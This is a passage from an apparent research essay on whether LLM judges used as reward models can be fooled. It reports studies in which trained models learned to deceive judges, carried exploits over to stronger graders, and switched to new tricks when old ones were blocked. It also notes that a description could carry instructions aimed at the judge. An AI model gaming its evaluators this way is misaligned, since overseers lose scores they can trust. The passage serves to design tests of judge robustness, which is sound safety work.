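Wang tested whether answers that had fooled Qwen judges would also fool a Llama judge with three billion parameters. Answers that had fooled the smallest Qwen judge had almost no extra success against the Llama judge, but those that had fooled the two larger ones sometimes did. The effect was 7% to 36% on the scale used in the table above, though the grading program inflated some of these figures by misreading correct answers. A possible explanation for the difference is that better judges make fewer errors unique to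 them, so the errors that remain are more likely to be shared with other judges.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found much stronger transfer. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before giving a score. The model learned to deceive the judge, and its answers also deceived two stronger models, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1. On a creative-writing test graded by GPT-4.1, the trained model beat Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

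The small judge was trained on gpt-oss-120b's verdicts and reasoning, so the two were not independent. GPT-4.1 was not involved in that training, so its mistakes are better evidence for the pessimistic view. But even separately trained language models share much of their training text. A cleaner experiment would train judges on different collections of text and on ratings from different groups of people.

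### The cost of finding the next error

The last experiment would measure how many outcomes a search has to try before it finds one that the judge scores highly but people reject. Researchers would add these errors to the judge's training data, retrain the judge and search again. If the number of tries started at 10,000 and rose tenfold each round, it would reach ten billion after six rounds. If it rose from 10,000 to 50,000 and then stayed near 70,000, further rounds would add little protection.

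Each round needs at least one kind of search that was not used in training. Bukharin's team could no longer fool its reward model after two rounds, but it used the same kind of search each time. In each of four further runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked one of the tricks their model had learned, and the model exploited another.

Beigi and colleagues measured how well a detector trained on one kind of exploit recognized others. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, detectors for flattery and for needless length scored 0.75 to 0.77 on each other's cases. Detectors scored only 0.55 to 0.62 when they were trained on cheating in programming tasks and tested on another exploit, or the reverse. So a judge that resists familiar exploits may still be vulnerable to very different ones.

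The judge could also overfit to the cases used to tune it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes six rounds of adjusting a code-quality judge to match expert labels for 54 programs. The adjustments came to fit the ten tuning cases better than they fitted the experts' judgement in general. Researchers would need to set aside some human ratings and never use them for tuning.

### When people are the gold score

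All four experiments rely on people to recognize a bad outcome, but people can be mistaken about what they see. In an early experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and rewarded it for grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes correcting for such mistakes by working out what the person believed. If people thought they saw a grasp, their approval is evidence that they value grasping, not a hand in front of a ball.

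In this model, an outcome's value is the sum of its features, each multiplied by how much a person values it. The person's rating uses the same weights but counts the features the person believes are present. Suppose someone gives a town 3 points if its residents are happy and another 7 if they are free to leave. If this person sees a happy town but not its locked gates, and so believes the residents can leave, they rate it 10, although its value by their own standards is 3.

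To divide the 10 points, researchers need to know that the person believed the residents were free, and they also need a second rating, such as a 3 for a happy town with visibly locked gates. Lang and Forré prove that ratings can identify the person's values if the beliefs behind them cover enough different combinations of features. Researchers don't need to describe those beliefs exactly, as long as their model is flexible enough to include the true ones. Lang and Forré suggest using large pretrained models to represent the beliefs, but their work is theoretical and uses no real ratings.

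Correcting false beliefs doesn't remove disagreements about values. Two people might fully understand a town where everyone lies in bed in permanent, drug-induced bliss, with no illness or regret, and still rate it differently. Someone who cares only about how people feel might give it 10, while someone who cares about freedom and achievement might give it 0. Their average of 5 would be the same as if both found the town mediocre, but the two cases call for different conclusions.

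Researchers could reduce confusion by giving raters the full facts, checking their understanding and allowing time for discussion. They could then count an outcome as a clear error only if, say, 90% of informed raters rejected it, and report divided verdicts separately. Optimists and pessimists would have to agree on the threshold beforehand. Even then, 90% of today's raters could share a mistake that the experiment could not detect.

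### Results that would not count

A divided verdict on permanent bliss would not show that the judge had learned human values incorrectly, because people have no agreed answer for it to learn. It would be a reason not to let a machine impose one answer on everyone. High-scoring gibberish that describes nothing would not show that the judge misjudges possible futures. Neither would a high-scoring description that contains instructions to the judge, so the simulated towns need a fixed format. An attack on a small or outdated judge would provide little evidence about the best current ones.

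Better accuracy on human-written dilemmas would not be evidence for the optimists' view, and neither would a correct verdict on Yudkowsky's molecular smileys. Higher ratings after a little optimization would not count either, because both sides expect them. Given Liu's results, a high gold score from another language model would count only if people agreed with it.

A failed search is harder to interpret. If several independent teams each made ten million tries, using different methods, and found no clear error, developers would have good reason to trust the judge against searches of that kind and size. They would have much less reason to trust it with an optimizer that could search a trillion outcomes or invent a new method.
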